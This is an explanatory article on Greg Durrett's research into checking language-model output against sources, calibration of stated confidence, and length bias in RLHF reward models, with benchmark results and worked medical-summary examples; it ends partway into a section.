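# Greg Durrett on factuality, calibration and length bias in language models

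## Greg Durrett's work and his stated views on reliable AI

Greg Durrett is a computer scientist at New York University (NYU) who works on natural language processing, the field that builds programs to read and write human language. Most of his recent research is on language models, which learn to predict the next word from large amounts of text and so can write answers, summaries and computer code. These models write fluently whether or not they are right. Durrett's group has studied how to tell whether a source document supports what a model writes, whether the confidence a model states matches how often it is right, and whether training on people's preferences mostly teaches a model to write longer answers.

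According to his CV, Durrett earned degrees in computer science and mathematics at MIT in 2010 and a doctorate at Berkeley in August 2016, with a thesis on how programs identify the people and things that a text mentions. After a year at Semantic Machines, a company in Berkeley, he joined the University of Texas at Austin in September 2017 and became an associate professor there in 2023. He moved to NYU in fall 2025, according to his old Texas page, and is now an associate professor of computer science and data science there, though he is still commonly described as a Texas professor.

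His research group, the TAUR Lab (for Text Analysis, Understanding, and Reasoning), is now at NYU too. His students did much of the work. The former students NYU lists include Tanya Goyal, who is now at Cornell; Liyan Tang, who finished a doctorate in 2026 and went to Google Research; and Prasann Singhal, who worked with Durrett as an undergraduate. Two of the three lines of research began before ChatGPT. In 2020 Durrett published a paper on confidence with Shrey Desai, then an undergraduate, and one on factual errors with Goyal.

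### Three separate faults

Suppose a hospital uses a language model to summarise doctors' notes. A doctor writes that a patient takes 25 milligrams of metoprolol, a heart drug, twice a day, but the summary gives the dose as 50. Researchers call the false dose a hallucination. It is a failure of grounded factuality, which requires a given source document to support each statement in an output. The test compares the summary only with the note, so a summary that repeats a doctor's mistaken dose passes.

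Now suppose the model attaches a confidence of 90% to the dose. Checking whether 90% was the right figure requires a large batch of summaries. If only 60% of the doses that the model gave at 90% are right, the model is overconfident by 30 points. A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 70% of the claims it makes at 70% confidence are right. A nurse who double-checks only the doses below 80% would accept every dose in that batch unchecked, and four in ten would be wrong.

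Finally, length bias is a preference for longer answers beyond what their quality warrants. Suppose the hospital shows its doctors two summaries of the same note, one with 60 words and one with 200, and asks which is better. Most of the doctors pick the longer one, though it only repeats the diagnosis and adds some general advice about diet. If the extra words had listed the patient's allergies, the longer summary might have been better. The bias is in the judge, whether a person or a model, and a model learns to write long answers when its training rewards them.

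Each fault can occur without the others. If a model reports 60% confidence in its doses and gets 60% of them right, it is perfectly calibrated, but 40% of its doses are still wrong. A model that copies every dose correctly but reports 60% confidence makes no factual errors and is badly calibrated because it is underconfident. Doctors can prefer the padded summary even when both summaries have the right dose and a sensible confidence.

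So fixing one fault may do nothing for another. A program that compares each statement with the note can catch the 50 milligrams but leave the 90% as misleading as before. The faults do interact, though. A 200-word summary usually makes more claims than a 60-word one, so it has more chances to be wrong.

### How training on human preferences works

Length bias gets into models mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a multi-stage process that trains a model to score well on a learned estimate of human preferences.

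After its initial training on text, a model only continues text, so if it is given a doctor's note, it may well write another one. Developers therefore first collect example answers, here good summaries of notes, and train the model to imitate them. This step is called supervised fine-tuning, and RLHF starts from the resulting SFT model.

The SFT model then writes two answers to the same request, and a person marks the better one. Developers collect many thousands of these preference pairs. Each pair records which answer the person preferred, but usually not why.

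Next, developers train a second model, the reward model, on the pairs until it tends to give the preferred answer the higher score. People are too slow and expensive to judge every answer that the final stage produces, but the reward model can score them all, including summaries that no doctor has read.

During reinforcement learning, the language model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm (often PPO) adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The cycle then repeats with new requests.

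The reward model learned from ordinary answers, so its scores are less reliable for text unlike anything in its training. A language model trained to score well can drift towards such text. Developers therefore subtract a KL penalty from the score. The penalty grows as the model's word probabilities move away from those of the SFT model, as measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities differs from another. A heavier penalty keeps the model closer to the SFT model but leaves less room to raise its score.

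If the doctors leaned towards longer summaries, length predicts the winner in the preference pairs, and the reward model can do well on its training data partly by favouring length. Reinforcement learning then increases whatever the reward model favours, so summaries can get longer even if no one asked for long ones. Durrett studied this possibility in 2023 with Singhal, Goyal and Jiacheng Xu. The training process also has no step that checks the dose against the note, or the model's stated confidence against how often it is right, unless the people marking the pairs do so on their own.

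### What Durrett has said about reliability

Durrett has stated his general views mostly in his talk abstracts. An abstract gives a thesis but little of the evidence for it, so these are best read as statements of direction.

The earliest of them is the abstract for *Making LLMs Right*, a talk at Georgetown University, apparently the one that his curriculum vitae dates to November 2023. Critics had complained that large language models (LLMs) state false things. Durrett answered that the errors "are not random" and that models do some tasks, such as summarisation, quite reliably, while others, such as arithmetic, are "fundamentally unreliable". If he is right, an engineer should give a model only the parts of a job that it does well. For instance, a model can translate a problem from ordinary language into a formal specification for conventional software to solve, or break an argument into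 steps small enough to check. Durrett and his colleagues also built a test of harder reasoning out of stories, including murder mysteries.

In the second half of the talk, Durrett discussed checking an answer after the model has written it. He modeled his approach on human fact-checkers, who split a claim into pieces and explain whether each piece is right. A sentence about the metoprolol might contain a drug, a dose, a frequency and a reason for the prescription, with only the dose wrong.

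The boundary this argument relies on has moved since 2023. Durrett's April 2026 abstract for the *Machine Learning and AI Seminar Series* (2026) at Columbia's Data Science Institute begins with models that solve competition-level mathematics problems and debug complex code. Arithmetic no longer looks like a good example of a permanent weakness, and a system designed around the 2023 boundary would now hand over work that the model can do itself. The advice to find out where the boundary lies still holds, but someone has to keep checking. It is also unclear how reliable "quite reliably" is. A summariser can be right about nearly everything and still get a dose wrong, which is presumably why Durrett's group went on studying factual errors in summaries even though summarisation was on his list of strengths.

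Durrett put more emphasis on checking model output in the University of Chicago's *Specializing LLMs for Reliability* (2025), the abstract of a talk he gave on February 13, 2025. He wrote that models not only get facts wrong but also state wrong deductions convincingly and show confirmation bias. He argued that automating fine-grained evaluation, which judges each statement separately instead of giving the whole answer one mark, gives "a level of understanding necessary for further progress". His example was MiniCheck, his group's program for checking statements against a source document. He also argued that studying the inner workings of models can improve their training, and he listed inconsistency across different inputs among their most fundamental limitations. He gave the talk again in New York less than three weeks later, under the same title, and moved evaluation to the beginning,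 according to NYU's *Specializing LLMs for Reliability* (2025).

"Necessary" may be too strong, since a lot of progress in mathematics and programming has come from a much coarser signal, such as whether the final answer is correct or the program passes its tests. The claim is more convincing for tasks without such a signal, such as summarizing a medical note. A summary has no final answer to check, and one wrong dose among twenty correct statements barely changes an overall score.

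In the 2026 Columbia abstract, Durrett attributes the abilities of current models to more data of several kinds, including the practice environments used in reinforcement learning. He expects scaling to bring further successes but also discusses problems it leaves unresolved. One is the calibration of a model's decisions. His group found that a model told its chances of success at a task can weigh the benefits and drawbacks of its next step, which is the idea behind a method called Calibrate-Then-Act. Another is creativity, where he points to limits in tasks such as coming up with scientific ideas, and to a new benchmark, CREATE, that tests how well models make associations. On his website, Durrett writes that language models still fall short in medical information processing, scientific discovery and legal reasoning.

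Durrett's posts on the social network Bluesky mostly announce his students' papers, but a few express opinions. In April 2025 he wrote about the "generator-validator gap", in which a model gives an answer but calls it incorrect when asked to judge it. He was "pleasantly surprised" by how well a training method based on ranking had closed the gap. The same month he described work on measuring the similarity of model-written texts as a step towards fixing their "sameyness". In June he praised a new test of astronomy programming for taking on a "bite-sized" scientific task rather than automating all of research.

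In 2024 the hosts of UT Austin's podcast episode *Rise of the LLMs* asked Durrett whether chatbots would outdo people, take their jobs, spread disinformation and repeat human biases. That August, as the school year began in Texas, he told the television station KXAN that chatbots are very useful and that students will have to learn when to use them and when not to. This is a simpler version of the Georgetown argument, since students can only choose well if they know which tasks a chatbot does reliably. According to UT Austin's *Greg Durrett* page, which reproduces the remark, he was also teaching a course on language models for educators.

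### The Science of Safe AI workshop

Durrett was also one of four discussion leads at a workshop on AI safety run by the National Science Foundation (NSF), the US agency that funds much of the country's university research. About eighty people, most of them academics, met at the University of Pennsylvania on February 26, 2025. *Science of Safe AI* (Alur, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) summarises the workshop, which had four working groups on defining safety, designing for it, analysing it, and attacks and defences. The summary does not match leads to groups, so no passage can be taken as Durrett's personal opinion.

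The participants wanted safety to be a "first-class design objective", meaning that engineers should build it into learning algorithms from the start, alongside accuracy. They agreed that the meaning of safety depends on the setting, and could include avoiding collisions for an aircraft or avoiding hallucinations for a program that generates text. They also asked how to rigorously measure the uncertainty of a model's predictions, a problem close to calibration. They noted that monitoring a system in use is hard because the right answer is usually not yet known. Grounded fact-checking avoids part of that difficulty because the doctor's note is available for comparison.

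Alur and colleagues argued that because the value of safety is hard to monetise, industry gives it less priority, which makes it a particularly worthwhile subject for government-funded academic research. They offered no figures on what companies spend, and researchers who depend on government grants have an interest in the conclusion. There is a market for at least some reliability. Bespoke Labs, which lists Durrett as an advisor, sells environments for training AI agents on the promise that the agents will become dependable. The economic argument seems stronger for harms to people other than the customer.

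Some of Durrett's funding came from a programme concerned with AI risk. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, lists him among the recipients in *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022), under techniques for enhancing human feedback. Alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. His project with Eunsol Choi and Ray Mooney was about using people's edits and explanations to help models write long, knowledge-rich texts. The NSF is funding his research on reasoning in natural language until June 2027.

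Durrett's talk abstracts, biographies and Bluesky posts contain no statement about catastrophic risk from AI, pausing its development or regulating it. His alignment grant and his place at a safety workshop do not show his views on these issues.

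## Factuality: checking a model's text against its source

### What counts as support

A checker for grounded factuality takes a document and a claim, usually one sentence of a model's output, and returns 1 if the document supports the claim and 0 if it does not. Support means that everything in the claim follows logically from the document, according to *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, the web page of LLM-AggreFact, a public ranking that Durrett's group started. Claims that the document contradicts and claims about things it never mentions both get a 0.

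This kind of check can pass a false claim, like the doctor's mistaken dose, and fail a true one. If the note says only that the patient takes metoprolol, and the summary adds that metoprolol slows the heart, the addition is true but gets a 0. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) states this convention explicitly. It applies even to textbook facts because a checker that accepted whatever seemed true would let through every error it shared with the model, and a nurse could no longer trace each statement back to the note.

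The definition is harder to apply when the source only implies something. In *MiniCheck*, Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024) discuss the claim that a woman lived with and later married James Ballard in Spean Bridge, in the Scottish Highlands. The passage mentions only that the couple lived there after the marriage. They could have married in Glasgow and then moved, so on a strict reading the claim gets a 0. Tang, Laban and Durrett concede that it is reasonable to suppose the couple married in Spean Bridge, and a reader who takes support to mean "what a sensible person would conclude" would give the claim a 1. Three of the paper's authors independently labelled 80 pairs of documents and claims, then settled their differences. On average, their original labels matched the final ones only 85% of the time on one half of the pairs and 88% on the other.

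Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, conceded in a footnote that factuality is "ill-defined" for inferences and world knowledge, and that judgments of it depend on who labels each dataset. They added that the models of the time rarely produced such cases. Later audits of the labels show that this reassurance no longer holds.

### From grammatical relations to questions

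Early checkers used models of textual entailment, the task of deciding whether one text follows from another. These models produced a single result for a whole sentence and could not show which part was wrong. Goyal and Durrett (2020), in *Evaluating Factuality in Generation with Dependency-level Entailment*, checked each grammatical relation separately. If a summary reads "the patient takes 50 milligrams of metoprolol" but the doctor's note gives the dose as 25, the note supports the relation between "takes" and "metoprolol" but not the one between "50" and "milligrams". Strictly, one unsupported relation should make the whole sentence count as unsupported, but scoring a sentence by its worst relation was unstable, so Goyal and Durrett averaged the scores.

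People find individual relations hard to label, so Goyal and Durrett generated the labels automatically. A paraphrasing program wrote ten versions of each sentence and ranked them. Relations from the original or from a good paraphrase counted as supported, while most new relations in the lowest-ranked versions counted as errors. These labels agreed with hand labels 82% of the time. The best model matched the automatic labels on 88.4% of new relations, compared with 72.7% for always answering "supported". However, a model can score well on this test partly by reproducing the labels' mistakes.

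A year later, Goyal and Durrett asked whether artificial errors resemble real ones. Other groups had trained checkers on artificial errors, made by swapping names, numbers or pronouns in correct summaries. They found that real errors looked different and varied with the kind of summary. When a leading model of the day wrote one-sentence summaries of BBC articles, 60% of its errors added information that was not in the article. Summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles had fewer errors, mostly from compressing or fusing sentences. Checkers trained on artificial errors did poorly on real ones, and training worked better when people had marked the exact words that were wrong.

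Question-answering metrics instead use a program that writes questions from the summary, answers them from the source and compares the answers. Since each question concerns one detail, this should locate errors. Ryo Kamoi, Goyal and Durrett explained in 2023 that it often fails because errors in the summary get into the questions. Suppose a note gives a patient's dose of metoprolol as 25 milligrams and the summary says 50. The question "Why does the patient take 50 milligrams of metoprolol?" has no answer in the note, and the metric may then mark the reason for the prescription as wrong even though only the dose is.

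Also in 2023, Liyan Tang, Durrett and colleagues compared error detectors on nine pooled datasets of labelled summaries. No detector was best in all settings, and summaries from newer models were harder to check. All of these methods predate current language models and are now mainly of historical interest.

### How MiniCheck works

MiniCheck goes back to checking whole sentences, mainly because checking each fact separately takes many model calls. A biography of 110 to 150 words can contain 26 to 41 separate facts, so checking each one against five documents takes 130 to 205 calls. MiniCheck instead takes a document and a full sentence and gives a score between 0 and 1, without an explanation. A sentence that scores above 0.5 counts as supported. If there are several documents, only one needs to support the sentence.

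A sentence can contain several facts, and the evidence for one fact may be spread over several sentences of the source document. Tang, Laban and Durrett therefore wanted training examples in which no single sentence of the document is enough to check the claim. One of their two methods starts from a human-written claim, such as "Ana takes metoprolol and lives alone".

1. GPT-3.5 splits the claim into facts: Ana takes metoprolol, and Ana lives alone.
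2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that establish it only together, such as "Ana takes the drug that Dr Cruz prescribed in May" and "Dr Cruz prescribed only metoprolol in May".
3. GPT-4 writes a document that works in all of these sentences without stating the conclusions. This document supports the claim.
4. GPT-4 writes another document without one of the sentences, say the one about what Dr Cruz prescribed. If the remaining material does not establish the fact in some other way, this document does not support the claim.
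5. The researchers also pair each document with smaller claims. The second document still supports "Ana lives alone".

The same claim therefore gets a 1 with one document and a 0 with a very similar one, so a model cannot learn to answer from a general resemblance between the claim and the document.

The other method starts from real documents, so that the training text is closer to the text a checker is used on. GPT-4 summarises a third of a document in one sentence. The researchers then delete the sentences of that passage one at a time and recheck which facts in the summary it still supports. They also test the summary against the other two thirds of the document, which may repeat the same information in different words.

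The two methods produced 14,000 examples. The researchers added 21,000 from an existing collection of entailment problems and trained Flan-T5, a small model with 770 million parameters (its adjustable numbers). In a hand-checked sample of 80, about a fifth of the synthetic labels were wrong. Even so, removing the synthetic data lowered the model's score from 74.7 to 59.9.

Those scores come from LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark that the same paper introduced. It combined ten existing datasets, with about 13,000 test claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported. Most of the claims come from language models. They include summaries of news articles, interviews and city council meetings, and answers to questions that experts or search users might ask. One dataset pairs Wikipedia sentences with the sources they cite.

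The benchmark measures balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of supported claims that a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it rejects. If 90 of 100 claims are supported, a checker that accepts everything is right 90% of the time but has a balanced accuracy of 50%. The benchmark then averages the scores of all its datasets, so a small dataset counts as much as a large one.

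MiniCheck scored 74.7, against 75.3 for GPT-4 and 70.4 for the best earlier specialised checker. Running the whole test cost $0.24 with MiniCheck and $107 with GPT-4, more than 400 times as much. MiniCheck's lower price made it affordable to check every sentence a model writes, the kind of fine-grained evaluation that Durrett has argued for. But MiniCheck was still not reliable. On ExpertQA, a set of answers to experts' questions, it scored 59.0 and GPT-4 scored 59.2, not far above the 50 expected from random guessing.

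Tang, Laban and Durrett also tested whether a checker does better if another model first splits each sentence into single facts. GPT-4 gained 0.3 points and MiniCheck lost 1.4, while the cost rose two to four times. They concluded that splitting was not worth it for this benchmark.

### Molecular Facts

Many other systems do split text into short claims, which makes it easier to search for evidence and to see exactly what is wrong. But a short claim can lose context that it needs. In *Molecular Facts*, Gunjal and Durrett (2024) use the example of Ann Jansson, a Swedish footballer. Suppose a model writes her biography and wrongly credits her with a medal at the 1986 European Athletics Championships. The claim taken from that biography would be "Ann Jansson won a medal at the 1986 European Athletics Championships". An article about a different Ann Jansson, an athlete who did win one, would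 support that claim, so the system would miss the error.

Writing "Ann Jansson, the Swedish footballer" fixes the problem, but adding her date of birth and her club creates another. An article about the right woman that leaves out her birthday no longer supports the whole claim, so a true statement about her could fail the check.

Gunjal and Durrett turned this trade-off into two criteria. The first, decontextuality, requires that the rewritten claim mean on its own exactly what the original meant in context. The second, minimality, selects from the rewrites that meet the first criterion the one that the most documents would support. "Swedish footballer" is better than the version with the birthday because more articles mention her sport than her date of birth. A claim that meets both criteria is a molecular fact, larger than an "atomic" one but no larger than necessary. To produce one, GPT-4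 first considers whether several people share the subject's name and what would tell them apart, such as a profession, and then rewrites the claim.

They tested this on 726 claims from biographies of people with namesakes. A checker had to reach the right verdict and, for a supported claim, match it to the right person's article. Accuracy was 68.7% with atomic facts and 74.7% with molecular ones. A simpler rewriting prompt did slightly better, at 76.2%, but a hand check of 25 claims found unnecessary information in 56% of its rewrites, compared with 24% for molecular facts. The case for molecular facts is therefore that they balance accuracy with brevity, though the evidence on brevity comes from a very small sample. The checker correctly rejected 22.4% of the unsupported claims in atomic form and 38.8% in molecular form, so even with molecular facts it accepted about six in ten unsupported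 claims.

In the MiniCheck experiments, adding context had not helped. The two results are compatible, because LLM-AggreFact pairs each claim with a document that is usually about the right subject. Context matters more when a search engine may return an article about someone else.

### Noisy labels and disputed support

Every score so far depends on human labels, and some of those labels are wrong. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) examined 1,749 examples from 14 datasets, including all 11 then in LLM-AggreFact. They ran four large models on the examples and looked for cases where a model's verdict differed from the human label and its reasons were convincing. People then reviewed 344 such cases and found that 117 labels were wrong, or 6.7% of the whole sample, and that another 159 cases, or 9.1%, had no clear answer. In the sample of CNN news summaries, the review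 reduced the number of examples labeled "unsupported" from 47 to 21.

A later version of MiniCheck with seven billion parameters fell from second to fifth among nine models after Seo and colleagues corrected the wrong labels and removed the unclear cases. The method may have put MiniCheck at a disadvantage, because reviewers saw only cases in which one of four large models had disagreed with the label, so every correction moved a label towards a large model's answer. Seo and colleagues left those four models out of the ranking but kept similar ones in. They also warn that the error rates do not apply to the full datasets, because they had filtered and balanced their sample first.

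Better labelling can fix the 117 errors but not the 159 unclear cases, which depend on what counts as support. In one, the document calls a football club "United" and the claim calls it the "Red Devils". Anyone who follows Manchester United will accept the claim, but someone who doesn't know the nickname may reject it. Rounding 1000.3 to 1000 raises a similar question. A hospital could settle such questions for itself by listing the abbreviations and roundings it accepts, but a benchmark built from eleven datasets mixes the habits of eleven groups of labellers.

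Checkers with similar scores also make different mistakes. Godbole and Jia (2025), in *Verify with Caution*, compared GPT-4 Turbo, which scored 76.2 on LLM-AggreFact, with the seven-billion-parameter MiniCheck, which scored 77.4. In five of the 14 sets they studied, the two checkers agreed on fewer than half of the claims that either had flagged as unsupported. All the checkers in the study also relied on shared wording. They tended to reject correct paraphrases, and when a summary copied most of its words from the source, they caught only about half of the unsupported claims. One such error would be a wrong dose in an otherwise copied sentence.

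The pattern persists with current models. On 495 claims, Do Rosario and Atef found no significant difference in balanced accuracy between OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Jev, a commercial checker that costs 187 times less. But Astra let through 14% of the unsupported claims and Jev 23%, a difference that matters more to a hospital than balanced accuracy does.

When few statements are unsupported, most of a checker's warnings can be false alarms. Suppose a set of summaries contains 1,000 statements, of which 50 are unsupported, and a checker catches 67% of the unsupported statements and accepts 89% of the rest. Those are roughly one commercial model's rates on LLM-AggreFact. The checker flags about 33 real errors and 104 correct statements, so about three in four warnings are false. In an audit reported in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), human annotators confirmed 97% of one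 automatic method's "supported" verdicts but only 65% of its "unsupported" ones, counting only cases where the two annotators agreed.

A checker can also be wrong because its documents are wrong. MiniCheck accepts a claim if any one document supports it, so a single unreliable search result can make it accept a false claim. LLM-AggreFact can't be used to measure how often this happens, because it supplies a document with every claim and treats that document as true. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* that a fact-checking score depends partly on which sources count as evidence. Their Japanese benchmark of 1,913 claims uses a preselected set of web sources, which makes results easier to interpret, but a deployed system still has to choose its own sources.

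### Where MiniCheck stands now

Bespoke Labs trained the seven-billion-parameter MiniCheck, which ranked first when the public leaderboard opened. By November 2026, no version of MiniCheck was in the top six, which scored from 77.8 to 79.5 according to Hobbs and Hinson's *GauntletScore* (2026). The leader was nimble-v4-max, also from Bespoke Labs, which Durrett advises. It is one of a new class of "decision models", which return a choice with a probability instead of writing text. Hobbs and Hinson's company sells the GauntletScore system, which combines three commercial models and scored 79.51, a statistical tie with the leader. They acknowledge that such small gaps mean little, and that any system on the leaderboard may have seen the test labels in training because the labels are public.

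The best score has risen by only about two points since MiniCheck's 77.4. Hobbs and Hinson also tested a general-purpose frontier model on its own, on a tenth of the claims, and it scored 79.6. Faulty and disputed labels are a likely reason that such different systems level off at nearly the same score, and the benchmark may no longer distinguish between the best checkers.

MiniCheck has a clearer weakness on claims that take several steps of reasoning to check. Seo and colleagues tested it on CoverBench, which includes financial tables and other structured data. It scored 59.3, while OpenAI's o1 scored 75.1 with a few worked examples in its prompt. They then extended MiniCheck's approach by training their own small checker, ClearCheck, on synthetic multi-step problems. ClearCheck scored 66.0, which suggests that MiniCheck's weakness comes partly from its training data.

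Newer small checkers also try to supply the explanations that MiniCheck lacks. *ThinknCheck* (2026) trains a model to write short reasoning before answering yes or no. *InFi-Check* (January 2026) makes finer distinctions between types of error, though it still describes MiniCheck as the state of the art for yes-or-no checking. MiniCheck also remains very cheap. Checking 13,000 claims originally cost $0.24, or about two cents per thousand, while Do Rosario and Atef paid about five cents per thousand for Jev and almost nine dollars per thousand for Astra.

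Other benchmarks test the model that writes the text. In FACTS Grounding (Google DeepMind, 2024), a model gets a document and a request and has to answer from the document alone. Google keeps 859 of the 1,719 examples private, which helps prevent the kind of leak that could affect LLM-AggreFact. Grounding later became one of four parts of a larger suite, on which every model tested scored below 70% overall (Google DeepMind, 2025).

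Newer models are not consistently better at staying faithful to their source. Hobbs and Hinson cite an October 2026 ranking by the company Vectara, which tests how faithfully models summarise documents. The latest releases from four leading American developers hallucinated at rates between 6.5% and 19.2%, compared with 5.6% for GPT-4.1, from April 2025. Vectara detects hallucinations with an automatic checker, so if newer models paraphrase more freely, some of the difference could come from false alarms.

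## Length bias: what RLHF rewards

Researchers had known since at least 2020 that answers get longer after RLHF, but mostly dismissed this as a side effect of the training algorithm. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023, revised 2024), Singhal, Xu and colleagues asked how much of the apparent improvement is just extra length.

### The setup

They trained their reward models with the standard Bradley-Terry formula, which turns two scores into the probability that a person prefers the first answer:

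P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = exp(R(x, y₁)) / [exp(R(x, y₁)) + exp(R(x, y₂))]

Here x is the request, y₁ and y₂ are the two answers, and R is the reward model's score. The probability that an answer is preferred depends only on the difference between the scores. It is 50% if the scores are equal, 73% if the answer leads by one point, and 88% if it leads by two. Training adjusts R to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible.

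PPO then trains the language model to maximise

R_PPO(x, y) = R(x, y) − λ · D_KL(π_RL(y | x) ‖ π_SFT(y | x))

where π_SFT and π_RL are the probabilities that the SFT model and the model in training assign to answers, D_KL is the divergence between them, and λ is the weight of the KL penalty, normally 0.04 in this study. A long answer costs nothing extra as long as it resembles what the SFT model would write.

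The main experiments used Llama-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, and three sets of preference pairs. WebGPT has about 19,600 human-labelled pairs of answers to general questions. Stack has 100,000 pairs of answers to technical questions from StackExchange websites, where the answer with more upvotes counts as preferred. RLCD has 40,000 pairs from conversations, with no human labels. A model wrote both answers in each pair, one from a prompt that asked for a helpful answer and the other from a prompt that asked for an unhelpful one.

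PPO made the answers longer on all three datasets. The mean length rose from 100 to 230 tokens (words or pieces of words) on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. When asked why adults don't roll out of bed, the SFT model wrote one sentence about muscle memory. After PPO, it wrote a paragraph that also mentioned discomfort, the risk of injury, personal choice and medical conditions that make people move at night.

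### How much of the gain is independent of length

Longer answers got higher scores, so the mean reward could rise even if the model got no better at writing answers of a given length. Singhal and colleagues therefore grouped answers by length, in 20-token ranges, and compared the mean reward before and after PPO within each group. They averaged the differences, weighted by the number of answers in each group, and called the result the non-length reward gain.

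Suppose a hospital's summaries are all either short or long. Training raises the mean reward of the short ones from 0.20 to 0.25 and that of the long ones from 0.80 to 0.85. It also raises the share of long summaries from 20% to 80%. The overall mean rises by 0.41, from 0.32 to 0.73, but the mean within each length group rises by only 0.05. So about 12% of the gain is independent of length, and the rest comes from writing more long summaries.

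In the real experiments, the share was 2.0% on WebGPT, 53.4% on Stack and 27.2% on RLCD. Stack may be higher because its SFT answers were already close to the length limit, which left less to gain by writing more.

On WebGPT and Stack, few answers from before PPO were as long as those from after it, which left little to compare within each length group. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the test with a KL penalty three times as heavy, which kept the mean length on WebGPT down to 120 tokens. The share of WebGPT's reward gain not explained by length rose to 15.1%, so length still accounted for most of the gain, while the total gain fell from 0.82 to 0.20.

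The method attributes to length everything that correlates with it. If long answers score higher because they contain more facts, the reward for those facts is also counted as a length effect. The 2.0% therefore doesn't estimate how much of the improvement was real.

### Training on length alone

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that only counts tokens:

R*(y) = 1 − |len(y)/L − 1|

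L is a target length, set to 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. With a target of 156, an answer of 156 tokens scores 1, and answers of 78 and 234 tokens both score 0.5. Neither the question nor the answer's content affects the score.

They judged the results with AlpacaFarm, a set of twelve simulated annotators built on OpenAI's models. The annotators compared each method's answers with the SFT model's on 500 requests per dataset. The table gives the share of comparisons each method won, with the mean answer length in tokens in brackets.

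| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the learned reward model | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO with the length-only reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Length-only reward, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight SFT answers | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

The length-only reward came within two points of the learned reward model on every dataset, and on WebGPT it did so with answers about half as long. These judges could detect almost no added benefit from what the reward models had learned from thousands of preferences.

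The last row of the table shows a test of whether the judges simply liked long answers. It samples eight answers from the SFT model and keeps the longest, with no further training. On WebGPT and RLCD, these answers were longer than those from length-only training but won only about half of their comparisons, so length-only training must have changed something besides length. But on Stack, the two methods had similar answer lengths and win rates, so a preference for length could explain the whole result there.

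Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty made the difference. The easiest way to lengthen an answer is to repeat oneself, but the SFT model would rarely write such text, so the penalty discourages it. The model instead has to write long answers that the SFT model might have written, and these may be more descriptive. Results on WebGPT and RLCD were weaker without the penalty, which fits this explanation, but removing it made almost no difference on Stack.

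The judges used to compare answers can themselves be biased toward length. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports that GPT-4 strongly prefers longer answers as an evaluator. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues corrected a similar automatic judge for length, and its correlation with Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on people's votes, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. But agreement with people does not prove that a judge is neutral about length, because verbose and less helpful answers can mislead human evaluators too, according to *ODIN* (2024).

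### Attempted fixes and the diagnosis

Singhal and colleagues first tried to fix the reinforcement learning stage. They made the KL penalty heavier, penalised length directly, left out answers above a length limit and rescaled the rewards. Most of these changes produced shorter answers than ordinary PPO, but the answers were always longer than the SFT model's, and the reward was always lower than with ordinary PPO. Penalising or leaving out long answers often stopped the reward from rising at all.

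The most useful result came from rescaling the rewards on WebGPT, which cut the mean length from 230 tokens to 128. The shorter answers still won 49% of comparisons with those from ordinary PPO, so the extra 100 or so tokens had raised the reward with almost no effect on the judges' preferences.

The reward models were the main source of the problem. Among eight answers to the same request, length and reward had a mean correlation of 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. The preference labels were much less strongly linked to length. Always choosing the longer answer would have matched them only 55.7% of the time on WebGPT, 59.6% on Stack and 63.1% on RLCD. Correlations and match rates are on different scales, but the reward models seem to have turned a mild tendency in the data into a strong one. *Disentangling Length from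 Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* describes a similar amplification, in which models' answers grow by far more than the difference in length between preferred and rejected answers. The WebGPT reward model matched the labels only 61.5% of the time, less than six points better than always choosing the longer answer.

To find out why, Singhal and colleagues tracked each training pair over several passes through the data. They measured the model's confidence by how far it scored the preferred answer above the rejected one. For most pairs this gap stayed near zero, so the model learned little from them. The longer answer had usually won in the pairs it confidently got right, and the shorter answer in those it confidently got wrong. Singhal and colleagues concluded that reward models may rely too heavily on a small number of easy pairs that teach them to favour length. But those pairs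 were not the whole problem, since training on just the low-confidence pairs lowered the correlation between length and reward on WebGPT only slightly, from 0.72 to 0.67, and made the reward model less accurate.

Another fix was to balance the data by removing pairs until, for each size of length difference, the longer answer won as often as it lost. This worked well on Stack, where the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.55 to −0.09. PPO with the new reward model produced answers averaging 148 tokens, compared with 203 for the SFT model, and they won 57% of comparisons with ordinary PPO. On WebGPT, though, the balanced reward model was right only 52.6% of the time, barely better than chance. On RLCD the correlation stayed at 0.62, and the resulting answers won only 44% of comparisons with ordinary PPO. Balancing seems to help only if the data contain some other pattern that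 the reward model can learn.

A third method added pairs that rank a rejected answer to the right question above a good answer to a different question. It reduced the correlation on all three datasets without making the reward models less accurate, but Stack was the only dataset where the resulting language model did clearly better than one trained with ordinary PPO.

Length bias occurs with direct preference optimisation (DPO) as well as PPO. DPO, which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model, lengthened answers on WebGPT from 100 to 164 tokens. But not every kind of preference produces the bias. When Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on judgments of harmlessness instead of helpfulness, its scores correlated negatively with length (about −0.3), and PPO did not make the answers longer. They think this is because a short answer, such as a refusal,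 is often harmless.

### When longer answers are better

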